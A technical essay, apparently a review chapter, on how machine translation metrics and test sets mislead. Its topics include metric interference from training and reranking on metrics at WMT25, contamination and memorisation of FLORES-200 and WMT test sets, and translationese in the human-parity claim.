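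Salvin and Hingmire propose a correction that replaces each score with the score at the same rank in a shared distribution. If a translation scores higher than 80 percent of the others in its language and script, it receives the score that is higher than 80 percent of the shared distribution. This raised agreement with raters across all languages together from 0.300 to 0.399. It cannot improve agreement within a language, because it doesn't change the order of the translations. It also assumes that translations into each language are equally good on the whole, and it erases the difference if they are not.

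xCOMET and CometKiwi use the same vocabulary as COMET, so they cut the text into the same pieces, but Salvin and Hingmire did not test whether their scores shift as much. MetricX uses a different vocabulary and needs its own test.

### Copied text and the wrong language

Translation systems sometimes copy the source instead of translating it. CometKiwi could give these copies a high score because it compares the output with the source and receives no label for the target language. Kocmi and colleagues tested this at WMT25 by scoring human references, untranslated source texts and mixtures of the two with CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of the metric.

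| Text scored as the translation | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Whole reference | 0.55 |
| Whole source, copied | 0.23 |
| First quarter of the source, then the last three quarters of the reference | 0.46 |
| Last three quarters of the reference only | 0.46 |
| First half of the source, then the last half of the reference | 0.38 |
| Last half of the reference only | 0.41 |

On average, copying part of the source lowered the CometKiwi-XL score about as much as leaving that part out, though individual copied passages may still have scored high. The test covered only copied source text, not fluent text in a third language.

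Metrics can fail badly when the output is fluent but in the wrong variety of a language. In translation from English to Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language used across the Arab world. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking and GPT-4.1 came tenth, but human raters gave GPT-4.1 77.0 points and Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2.

People rated 18 systems for this language pair. Six scored above 50 and the other 12 scored 36 or less. An accurate metric would place each of the six above each of the 12, which makes 72 comparisons. The last column shows how many of these each metric got right, based on its published average scores.

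| Metric | Score for GPT-4.1 | Score for Shy-hunyuan-MT | Correct comparisons out of 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.265 | 0.388 | 6 |
| MetricX-24 (closer to zero is better) | −7.8 | −5.7 | 13 |
| GEMBA-ESA with Command A | 78.4 | 76.3 | 49 |
| GEMBA-ESA with GPT-4.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 65 |

CometKiwi-XL got every comparison wrong. Random guessing would have got about half of them right, so the metric must have rewarded something that the raters penalised. The obvious candidate is Modern Standard Arabic, since it dominates written Arabic and the metric's input, which is only the source and the output, doesn't specify which variety the user wanted. The three trained metrics made up most of the automatic ranking, and all three favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT.

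That system had also used related metrics as a training signal, which may have raised its scores further. But the same pattern appears with ONLINE-B, a public translation service that is unlikely to have trained on such metrics. CometKiwi-XL scored it well above GPT-4.1, while people gave it 1.7 points.

The GEMBA prompt names the target language, which probably helped the LLM judges. Even so, GPT-4.1 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 points, too high a score to alert anyone that raters considered the translation almost worthless. GPT-4.1 was also scoring its own translations, although it rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's slightly higher.

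A separate language-identification program can catch some of these errors. *Omnilingual MT* found that such programs successfully detected output in the wrong language. They are less reliable for closely related languages. The one Kocmi and colleagues used at WMT25 often labelled Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian, but recognised the same text as Serbian after they converted it to Cyrillic. Egyptian Arabic was not among the languages for which it flagged the most systems. An evaluator who needs a particular variety should have someone who speaks it read some of the output.

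### Why WMT25 used chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai

For Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the WMT25 organisers dropped all learned metrics and LLM judges from the automatic ranking. They used only chrF++, which adds single words and pairs of words to chrF's character sequences. Nobody had established that the other metrics were reliable for these languages, and the metrics' scores agreed unusually poorly with one another. Marathi had the same problem, but the organisers had to keep the learned metrics and judges for it because chrF++ requires human references and Marathi had none.

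Overlap metrics have weaknesses in languages with very little data too. Kumar, Jyothi and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Evaluating Extremely Low-Resource Machine Translation*, examine how BLEU and chrF++ respond to invented content, repetition, copied source text and changes in vowel signs in three such languages, including Bhojpuri and Magahi.

For Bhojpuri, chrF++ worked fairly well. Of the 153 pairs among the 18 systems that people rated, it put 128, or 84 percent, in the same order as the raters. It also picked the same winner. Its mistakes could still be large:

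| System | chrF++ | Place by chrF++ | Human score | Place by human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.6 | 1 | 94.9 | 1 |
| ONLINE-B | 37.1 | 4 | 67.2 | 14 |
| Claude 4 | 36.7 | 6 | 83.2 | 4 |
| IRB-MT | 28.9 | 16 | 59.6 | 15 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 28.8 | 17 | 1.7 | 18 |

IRB-MT and Shy-hunyuan-MT have almost the same chrF++ score, but people found one moderately useful and the other nearly worthless. The 84 percent may also be too high, because chrF++ scores partly determined which systems people rated.

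For Maasai, chrF++ agreed with the raters on only 89 of 153 system pairs, or 58 percent. It ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and the raters' favourite, Gemini 2.5 Pro, eighth. The raters put Shy-hunyuan-MT fifth. The disagreement may be due as much to the ratings as to chrF++, since the four Maasai raters hardly agreed with one another and gave even the human reference only 9.6 points out of 100. The systems also often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family. Because the translations are so poor and the ratings so uncertain, neither ranking is a sound basis for choosing a system.

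## How to combine metrics when systems are trained on them

Developers use metrics to build translation systems as well as to test them. A system built to score well on a metric will do so even if its translations haven't improved as much. This may be why Shy-hunyuan-MT led WMT's automatic ranking in 2025 but ranked lower when people rated its translations.

### How a metric becomes part of a system

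Before training, developers can use a metric to filter the data. They collect millions of translated sentence pairs of uneven quality, score them without references, and keep the best. The WMT25 organisers made this easy by publishing CometKiwi scores for the training data they recommended.

A metric can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model generates several translations of a text, the metric scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

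A metric can also be used for reranking, in which a trained system generates several candidate translations and outputs the one with the highest score. For WMT26, Wu and colleagues generated eight candidates with each of two language models and had an LLM judge compare them in pairs.

Minimum Bayes Risk (MBR) decoding is a kind of reranking that works with reference-based metrics. No reference exists for a new text, so the other candidates take its place. If H is the set of candidates and u(h, y) is the metric's score for candidate h with y as the reference, the system outputs:

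h* = argmax over h in H of (1/|H|) × Σ u(h, y), summed over all y in H

Suppose the candidates are "The flight is cancelled", "The flight has been cancelled" and "The flight is delayed". The metric gives 0.9 for the first two compared with each other, 0.5 for "is cancelled" against "is delayed", 0.4 for "has been cancelled" against "is delayed", and 1 for any candidate against itself. The candidates' average scores are 0.80, 0.77 and 0.63, so the system outputs "The flight is cancelled". The system tends to reject an error that occurs in only one candidate, but it would probably have chosen the incorrect "delayed" if most of the candidates had contained it.

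MBR decoding takes a lot of compute, because 1,000 candidates require a million comparisons for each sentence. Even so, Kocmi and colleagues found that 11 of the 36 teams at WMT25 used it.

### Why the score rises more than the quality

A candidate's score is its true quality plus the metric's error. Choosing the highest score therefore favours good translations, but it also favours translations that the metric happens to overrate. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of the expected gain in score that reflects better quality is:

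σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Here σ_q is the spread of the candidates' quality and σ_e is the spread of the metric's errors. If both are 1, half the gain in metric score is a real gain in quality. The table shows what this model predicts when a system outputs the best-scoring of 20 candidates.

| Measure | Expected gain over a random candidate |
| --- | --- |
| The metric that chose the candidate | 2.64 |
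| Another metric, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first metric's | 2.11 |
| Another metric, whose errors are unrelated | 1.32 |
| True quality | 1.32 |

A second metric measures the gain without bias only if its errors are unrelated to those of the metric used for selection. If their errors are related, the second metric still overstates the gain, though by less than the first.

The share of a score gain that reflects better translation also shrinks when the candidates are close in quality. Wu and colleagues took eight systems' translations of each English text in the WMT25 Chinese data and checked how often the translation a metric scored highest was also the one human raters scored highest. Chance would give 12.5 percent. The best learned metric, a large version of CometKiwi, matched the raters 14.1 percent of the time, and the LLM judge they chose for their own system matched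 them 20.2 percent of the time. The Chinese ratings were noisy, which lowers both figures. Still, a system that reranks close candidates with a metric so near chance would gain much more in score than in quality.

### MBR decoding under human evaluation

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use neural metrics for MBR decoding. One was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference without using the source. They generated 1,000 candidates for each sentence and compared the results with beam search, the usual method, which looks for the translation the model considers most probable. Professional translators marked the errors under MQM. These are the results for English to German:

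| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR decoding with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

MBR decoding with BLEURT improved the translations, lowering the error score by 18 percent compared with beam search. But BLEURT scored them above the human translation, whose error score was less than a quarter of theirs. BLEU underrated them, falling by almost nine points even though the experts considered them better than the beam search output.

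With candidates from a smaller, weaker model, BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5, while translators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. Reranking with a reference-free version of COMET did worse still. The metric scored the chosen translations above the human one, but the ratings fell from 4.47 for beam search to 3.44. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding is less likely to choose an unrelated sentence, because it differs from most of the other candidates.

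Three years later, MBR decoding with a single metric no longer reliably improved translations. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 candidates per segment with Gemini 1.0 Pro, and raters marked errors in six language pairs. Choosing a candidate with one metric did not generally beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next piece of text at each step, and some metrics led to significantly worse translations. For example, reranking with a reference-free MetricX raised the average xCOMET score from 82.3 to 84.4 but lowered quality according to the raters.

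Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the earlier gains came mostly from more fluent wording, which newer models produce anyway, while accuracy suffers. In one of their examples, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies in Chinese that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or xCOMET chose a translation saying the item was out of stock. Both metrics scored this translation above the correct greedy one, while CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored it lower.

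Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates with each metric and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Combining neural and overlap metrics this way produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding, probably because the metrics did not all overrate the same mistakes. However, only one rater judged each segment. A developer who puts every available metric into the decoder also has none left to test the system independently.

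### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used for both development and evaluation. They first tested for it in data filtering, where the metric's influence is indirect. They trained copies of a small language model on 80,000 examples each, chosen from a pool of ten million either at random or by highest score on a given metric. The table gives the scores for English to Chinese.

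| How the data was chosen | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| By CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| By xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| By MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

On each neural metric, the best-scoring model was the one trained on data selected with that metric. The scores therefore can't show which of the three filters is best, but they are good evidence that filtering helped, especially filtering with CometKiwi, which also raised chrF.

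The effect was stronger for MBR decoding. Choosing among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. A gain of more than one COMET point normally suggests that people prefer the new system more than 90 percent of the time, but that figure is probably too high here. Among segments whose chrF score had not changed, COMET rose by almost two points on average. MBR decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but less. Pombal and colleagues found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human scores from WMT 2024.

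At that conference, a system called Tower-v2 used COMET for MBR decoding and came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair, but not in the human one. Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2 to test a correction called MINTADJUST, which needs no human ratings. It trains a program to predict COMET scores from the scores of other metrics, using translations that COMET did not help to choose. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores of the affected system's translations with predicted ones.

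The correction helped only a little. Over all pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, it left soft pairwise accuracy unchanged at 0.828. In comparisons with the strongest rivals, these were the results:

| Method | Soft pairwise accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| COMET with the correction | 0.685 |
| COMET without it | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.648 |
| Average of several other metrics | 0.648 |
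| chrF | 0.456 |

Switching to MetricX or xCOMET was no better than keeping COMET, the metric that had interfered. Switching to chrF was much worse, which fits the 2021 finding that BLEU fell while quality rose. Some variants of the correction did better, with the best reaching 0.866 over all pairs, but Pombal and colleagues compared many variants on the same data, so that figure may be partly luck. The method also requires knowing which metric a developer used.

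### How AUTORANK combined five metrics

WMT designed AUTORANK, its 2025 automatic ranking, to depend less on any one metric. The ranking combined MetricX, xCOMET, CometKiwi and two GEMBA-ESA judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A).

The metrics use different scales, so the organisers first converted each system's average score x on each metric:

z = (x − median) / (Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₅)

Q₁₀₀ is the best system's score, and Q₂₅ is the 25th percentile, below which a quarter of the systems fall. If the scale ran from the worst system to the best, one broken system could squeeze all the others together near the top. The organisers then averaged each system's z over the metrics and stretched the averages to run from 1 for the best system to N for the worst, where N is the number of systems:

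AUTORANK = 1 + (N − 1) × (z_best − z) / (z_best − z_worst)

In the following invented example, the z values are in brackets.

| System | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge | MetricX | xCOMET | CometKiwi | Average z | AUTORANK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 84 (0.0) | 85 (0.5) | −5 (0.5) | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| B | 88 (0.4) | 80 (0.0) | −6 (0.0) | 0.58 (0.0) | 0.62 (0.0) | 0.08 | 1.67 |
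| C | 72 (−1.2) | 70 (−1.0) | −8 (−1.0) | 0.54 (−0.4) | 0.60 (−0.4) | −0.80 | 3.00 |

For the GPT-4.1 judge, the median is 84 and the best score is 88. With three systems, the 25th percentile lies halfway between the lowest score and the median, at 78. The divisor is 88 − 78, or 10, and System B gets (88 − 84)/10, or 0.4. B's average over the five metrics is 0.08, so its AUTORANK is 1 + 2 × (0.52 − 0.08)/(0.52 + 0.80), or 1.67.

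Suppose A's developers used xCOMET as a reward. If an evaluator removes xCOMET, the averages become 0.45, 0.10 and −0.90, and A still ranks first. But if the training also raised A's scores on CometKiwi and MetricX, these averages are still biased.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25

Shy-hunyuan-MT is an open model with seven billion parameters. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards, xCOMET-XXL and the GEMBA prompt with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. AUTORANK used a smaller xCOMET and the GEMBA prompt with other judges, so three of its five metrics closely resembled a reward. The other two, CometKiwi and MetricX, were not independent of the rewards either because, as Pombal and colleagues point out, most neural metrics have similar designs and training data.

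The WMT25 organisers expected the LLM judges to reduce the bias towards systems that rerank with learned metrics, but *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* noted that some participants had used GEMBA-ESA itself as a reward.

Shy-hunyuan-MT led AUTORANK for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, but human raters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in the top cluster of machine systems for 14 of the 16 language pairs. In 10 of those, it also matched or beat the human translation.

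The table compares the two systems for five of the language pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking. The rank range shows which places a system could hold, given the statistical uncertainty. Where there was a human translation, it counts as an entrant in the range.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank range with human raters | Its human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's human score |
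| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Korean (MQM, closer to zero is better) | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 |

For Korean, Shy-hunyuan-MT stayed in the top group, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translation. It was also the best of the small open systems for ten language pairs. The metrics correctly rated it as a strong system, but they rated it too highly.

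The scores for English to Czech show where the exaggeration came from:

| Rater or metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Command A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.609 |
| MetricX | −5.5 | −6.2 | −7.6 |
| Command A judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 82.5 |
| Human raters | 87.1 | 88.7 | 76.4 |

All three trained metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while both LLM judges and the human raters ranked it below. On xCOMET, Shy-hunyuan-MT led Gemini by more than Gemini led Command A, which the human raters scored 12 points below Gemini. AUTORANK weighted all five metrics equally, so Shy-hunyuan-MT's large leads on the trained metrics outweighed the judges' small preference for Gemini.

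Kocmi and colleagues say only that the difference between the rankings "may be due to" the rewards. Proving it would require a version of Shy-hunyuan-MT trained without them. Some other systems that used metrics in training or reranking also ranked lower with human raters than with automatic metrics. In2x, which used MBR decoding, had the second-best AUTORANK for Japanese but a rank range of 9–16 with human raters. But Algharb used both MBR decoding and quality estimation, and human raters placed it first for English to Chinese, above its automatic rank. The rewards also can't directly explain why Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for Maasai, because that ranking used only chrF++.

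### What WMT changed in 2026

AUTORANK's ranking remained the official result for the systems it kept out of the human evaluation in 2025. Human raters could therefore correct the rank of a system that AUTORANK had overrated, but they might never see one it had underrated. For Egyptian Arabic, IRB-MT ranked 22nd by AUTORANK and seventh with human raters, who evaluated it only because the organisers had reserved eight places for small open systems.

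For 2026, the organisers dropped both this selection and the preliminary automatic ranking. The WMT26 rules still let them exclude the worst submissions if there were far too many, except in the category for small open models. Their findings paper is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate.

These changes keep metrics from deciding the official result, but they don't stop developers from training on metrics. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard et al., 2026) describes Cohere's WMT26 system, which used LLM judges both to filter training data and as a reward in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning step didn't improve the average score even on GEMBA-ESA, which went from 80.1 to 80.0. It also made translation into a few low-resource languages worse because the judge was weak in them, so the team added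 another training step to repair the damage.

### Choosing a set of metrics

Few evaluators can have people rate every system, so most need a set of metrics that is hard to inflate all at once. Developers should record every metric that influences a system, including those they use to filter data or choose between versions, and keep at least one other metric out of development entirely. A different size of the same model doesn't count as held out, so xCOMET-XL, for example, is a poor test of a system trained on xCOMET-XXL.

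The held-out metric should use a different method from the metric the system was trained on and, if possible, different training data. A reasonable set is one learned metric, one LLM judge and, where a good reference exists, chrF. The judge should be neither the model that supplied the reward nor one of the systems under test. Reporting the scores separately is better than averaging them, because an average would have hidden the disagreement between trained metrics and judges for Czech.

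If all the metrics improve, as they did when Pombal and colleagues filtered data with CometKiwi, the improvement is probably real, though its size may be inflated. If only the metrics related to the reward improve, people should rate a sample before anyone claims progress. A fall in chrF alone is ambiguous, because BLEURT-based decoding in 2021 lowered the overlap scores but produced better translations.

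The Cohere system needs human ratings. On WMT26 texts, it scored 83.6 with GEMBA-ESA, compared with 68.2 for Google Translate. With xCOMET on another test set, Google Translate was slightly ahead, 80.8 to 80.6. The different texts may explain part of the reversal, but so may the use of LLM judges in training.

Evaluators often don't know how an outside system was trained. They can ask for its output without reranking or MBR decoding, which removes one source of inflated scores but not the effects of using metrics to filter training data or as training rewards. They can also check whether the system leads on only one family of metrics, which may mean it was optimized for them.

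Metrics disagree about single paragraphs too often for one disagreement to indicate a problem with the whole system. Kocmi and colleagues used each metric to divide the systems' translations of each paragraph into ten groups, from worst to best. For 24 percent of the translations, two metrics differed by at least six groups. Reading some of these paragraphs is an easy way to find errors like the seller's missing stock, where some metrics gave the translation a high score and others did not.

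## How a long-used test set becomes misleading

Even a metric that no developer has trained on can favour the wrong system if the test set is flawed. Some flaws develop as researchers reuse the test set, while others are there from the start but do more harm the longer the set stays in use.

The English-to-German test set from WMT 2014, often called newstest2014, has been in use for an unusually long time. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which compares how fast computers train neural networks, uses BLEU on this set to check that a translation model is good enough. *Exploring External Knowledge for Accurate modeling of Visual and Language Problems* (2023) still reported scores on it nine years after its release. It lists 25.16 points for an older convolutional network and 27.3 for a basic Transformer, and its new method beats the paper's own Transformer baseline by 0.6 points at the best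 setting.

### Luck in the best score

Suppose 20 systems are equally good, and each would average 27 BLEU points over many test sets of the same kind. On any one set, a system's score misses 27 by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, because some sentences happen to suit it and others don't. If these errors are independent, the expected highest score is:

27 + 1.87 × 0.5 ≈ 27.9

Here 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. If a researcher reports only the best system, it appears to have gained almost a point, but its expected gain on a new test set is zero.

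Under these assumptions, the best of the 20 has a 91 percent chance of scoring at least 0.6 points above 27. The gain reported in 2023 may still be real, but a reader can't judge it without knowing how many variants the researcher tried. The Transformer's lead of 2.1 points over the convolutional network is much less likely to be luck. The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of attempts, and even the best of 1,000 equal systems would gain only about 1.6 points.

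Variants of one system also tend to make the same mistakes on the same sentences. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from picking the best of 20 falls by half, to less than 0.5 points.

Gains from luck build up faster when developers use earlier test scores to build each new system. Suppose a developer has 20 ideas that don't improve translation, and each shifts the score on this test set by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the developer tests them separately and keeps the best one, the score rises by about 0.4 points. If the developer tests them in sequence and keeps every change that raises the score, it rises by about 1.6 points, assuming the shifts are additive.

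*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) makes the same distinction. It considers one-off tests of many models fairly safe because test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand examples. Even the larger version of newstest2014, however, has only about 3,000 sentences. The paper sees a greater risk in designs that depend on earlier test scores. Developers can avoid that risk within a project by using a development set to choose between variants, but the field as a whole can still build on whichever published methods did best on the same test set.

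### Little direct evidence of overfitting

No one seems to have tested this effect directly in translation. A test would require running old systems on new texts, with the texts and their references collected in the same way as those of 2014. If the systems' ranking differed from the published one by more than chance would explain, reuse of the test set would be a likely cause.

Such tests in image recognition have had reassuring results. On new versions of two widely used photograph collections, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percent for ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that newer models with better scores on the old sets also did better on the new ones, although their developers had more time to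 adapt to the old images.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that a study of more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The study compared the public ranking that competitors could see while they worked with the final ranking, which the organisers produced on separate data.

These findings make it unlikely that reuse alone has reversed the main results on newstest2014, but they are less useful for judging a lead of half a point. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* notes that tuning on the test set is common, yet no study has isolated its effect when every model in a comparison is tuned that way.

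Language research provides some indirect evidence. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Fedus, Narang and colleagues, 2021) retested many published changes to the Transformer under shared conditions and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. This could happen if the changes were selected because they scored well by chance, but Fedus and colleagues suspected that the gains depended on details of the original software. Most of the changes that did help were minor or came from the codebase used for the retest.

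### Test sentences in the training data

Contamination has much stronger experimental support. Once a test set is on the web, a language model may be trained on both the source texts and their references, and later output the memorized references.

Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, deliberately contaminated models with test examples. They first searched their training data, which came from public collections, for examples from WMT 2023 and other test sets. About 10 percent of the test examples were already there, so they removed those from the test. They then trained clean models with one billion and eight billion parameters, and made copies for which they included test examples in part of the training.

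Training the copies on each source together with its reference raised BLEU by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one. The average rise was 2.5 times as large for the larger model. Some of the gain might have come from better translation, since test examples are also good training data. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested five of the language pairs on WMT 2024, which the models had not been trained on. The average improvement was up to 26 points larger on the contaminated set than on the clean one.

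The details of the exposure mattered:

- Sources alone or references alone had small and inconsistent effects.
- Both texts, stored separately, had more effect than references alone but less than matched pairs.
- More copies usually raised the score further, though a single copy could already affect the larger model.
- The model partly forgot what it had seen. In one German-to-English test with 100 copies, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 after some 100,000 further training steps.
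- Examples scattered through training, as they would be in ordinary web data, inflated the final scores most.

Contamination made no clear difference for three languages that were almost absent from the training data. A model trained on 100 copies of the test examples scored 1.3 BLEU points on Yoruba to English, compared with 1.4 for the clean model. A model apparently needs some ability in a language before it can memorise translations from it.

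MetricX showed the same general pattern as BLEU, so using a learned metric does not avoid the problem. A memorised reference is usually a good translation, and a learned metric will tend to score it well. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because Kocyigit and colleagues could do only one training run per condition, with one order of the data. The trend towards larger effects may not continue beyond eight billion parameters.

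### FLORES-200 and languages the model had not seen

FLORES-200 is a test set with the same sentences in about 200 languages. It is often the only convenient choice for a less common language pair, but a model that has memorised the Tamil sentences can use them when translating into Tamil from any other language in the set.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, compared Bloomz, which its developers reported training on FLORES-200, with a Llama model of similar size that had no reported exposure to it. They tested every direction among 15 languages. Bloomz scored 40 to 90 BLEU when translating into eight of them, while Llama reached 30 to 40 only for a few widely used languages. On two other test sets, Bloomz scored close to zero from English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil, so it was not simply an excellent translator into those languages.

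Bloomz also scored more than 10 points, and higher than Llama, when translating from Ewe and Maori into several languages, although it had not been trained on Ewe or Maori. To confirm the cause, Tan and colleagues trained Llama on FLORES-200 translations between English and ten other languages until it had memorised many of them. BLEU then rose for most pairs that didn't include English, by up to 16 points, although the model had not been trained on those pairs. COMET fell for nearly all of them, probably because the model reproduced some references exactly while its other translations got worse.

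This result can be reconciled with the weak effect that Kocyigit and colleagues found for references alone, because they trained their models on those references without any source sentences. The models in the FLORES-200 experiments had learned to produce the references from source sentences, and a sentence with the same meaning in another language was apparently similar enough to make them produce the same references.

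Even a heavily altered source could do so. Tan and colleagues created new Vietnamese sources by translating the Portuguese versions with Llama. These shared much less wording with the original Vietnamese than a set of paraphrases did (31 BLEU points compared with 63). Yet Bloomz scored 79 points into Tamil from the new translations and only 62 from the paraphrases, so similar wording was not the only trigger.

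Names seemed a likely trigger for memorised text, because they often survived in poor translations. When Tan and colleagues replaced every name in the source, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU points. They suggest this as a way to detect memorisation, but the clean Llama model also lost about 10 points, because the reference keeps the original names. If "Paris" in the source becomes "Lisbon", a correct translation will contain "Lisbon" while the reference still has "Paris". A drop is therefore suspicious only if it is clearly larger than a clean model's, and here the two overlapped.

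Other ways to detect contamination also miss a lot. Kocyigit and colleagues searched for runs of eight tokens and flagged an example if the longest match covered more than 70 percent of its source or its reference. This method requires access to the training data, which most commercial developers don't provide. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, warn that searches for matching text also miss leaks through paraphrase or translation. This gap is serious for multilingual tests because many contain translated text. In their audit of 51 benchmarks, 56 percent of the dataset-language pairs consisted of text translated from English.

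Failing to find the test set in a model's training data doesn't show that the model is uncontaminated. A large gap between the model's scores on an old test set and on new, comparable text is better evidence of contamination, provided that other models don't show the same gap.

### Source texts that are already translations

WMT used to save money by building one test set for both directions of a language pair. For Chinese and English in 2017, the organisers took about 1,000 sentences from Chinese news and 1,000 from English news, and had each half translated into the other language. The Chinese-to-English test set therefore had 2,001 Chinese source sentences, but about half of them were human translations from English.

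Translated text often shows translationese, meaning simpler vocabulary and word order closer to the source language. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) compared equal amounts of text from the two halves of the test set and found that the ratio of different words to total words was 13 percent higher in the original Chinese than in the translated Chinese. Translating translated Chinese back into English should be easier than translating a Chinese newspaper, and few users need to do it.

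Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, compared the two halves for systems from WMT 2017 and 2018. Human raters gave nearly all the systems higher scores on the translated sources. The average difference was smallest for Russian to English, at 1.7 points out of 100, and largest for English to Latvian, at 18. BLEU scores showed no consistent pattern. They were 10 points higher on the translated half for German to English, but 6 points lower for English to German.

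A constant bonus for every system would not change their ranking. In most cases, human rankings were very similar on the two halves, but BLEU rankings changed more. For Turkish to English in 2018, the correlation between systems' scores on the two halves was only 0.106 for BLEU, compared with 0.703 for human scores. That was the worst case and involved few systems, so chance may have played a large part.

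Rankings can also shift without affecting the main conclusion. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) re-ranked the English-to-German systems of WMT 2017 using only source text originally written in English. The winner stayed the same, and although one system rose from ninth to fifth, it moved within a group that the raters could not reliably separate.

The effect is clearer for back-translation, a training method in which developers machine-translate target-language text into the source language and add the resulting pairs to the training data. *The University of Edinburgh's Submissions to the WMT19 News Translation Task* (2019) found that most of the benefit of back-translation for German to English appeared on sources that had been translated from English. In 2019, WMT used only sources first written in the source language, and the Edinburgh team could no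 longer reproduce the gains. The team gives the example of "Münchnerin", a woman from Munich. The word is common in German text, but English newspapers rarely describe anyone that way, so German machine-translated from English news contains few examples for a system to learn from.

### The claim of human parity

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between human ratings of the system's translations and human ratings of translations by people. The Chinese source text came from the WMT 2017 test set, and half of it had been translated from English.

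Graham and colleagues split the published ratings by the original language of the text. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Original language | Different sentences rated | Human translation | Microsoft's best system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

The machine led only on text originally written in English. Each system's 1,629 ratings also covered far fewer than 1,629 sentences, because raters had scored the same sentences many times. If parity means finding no significant difference, a small sample makes parity easier to declare.

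Toral and colleagues had five people rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's. On 299 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's. On 204 sentences originally written in English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Those 204 sentences came from only eight articles, so their topics may have contributed to the different results.

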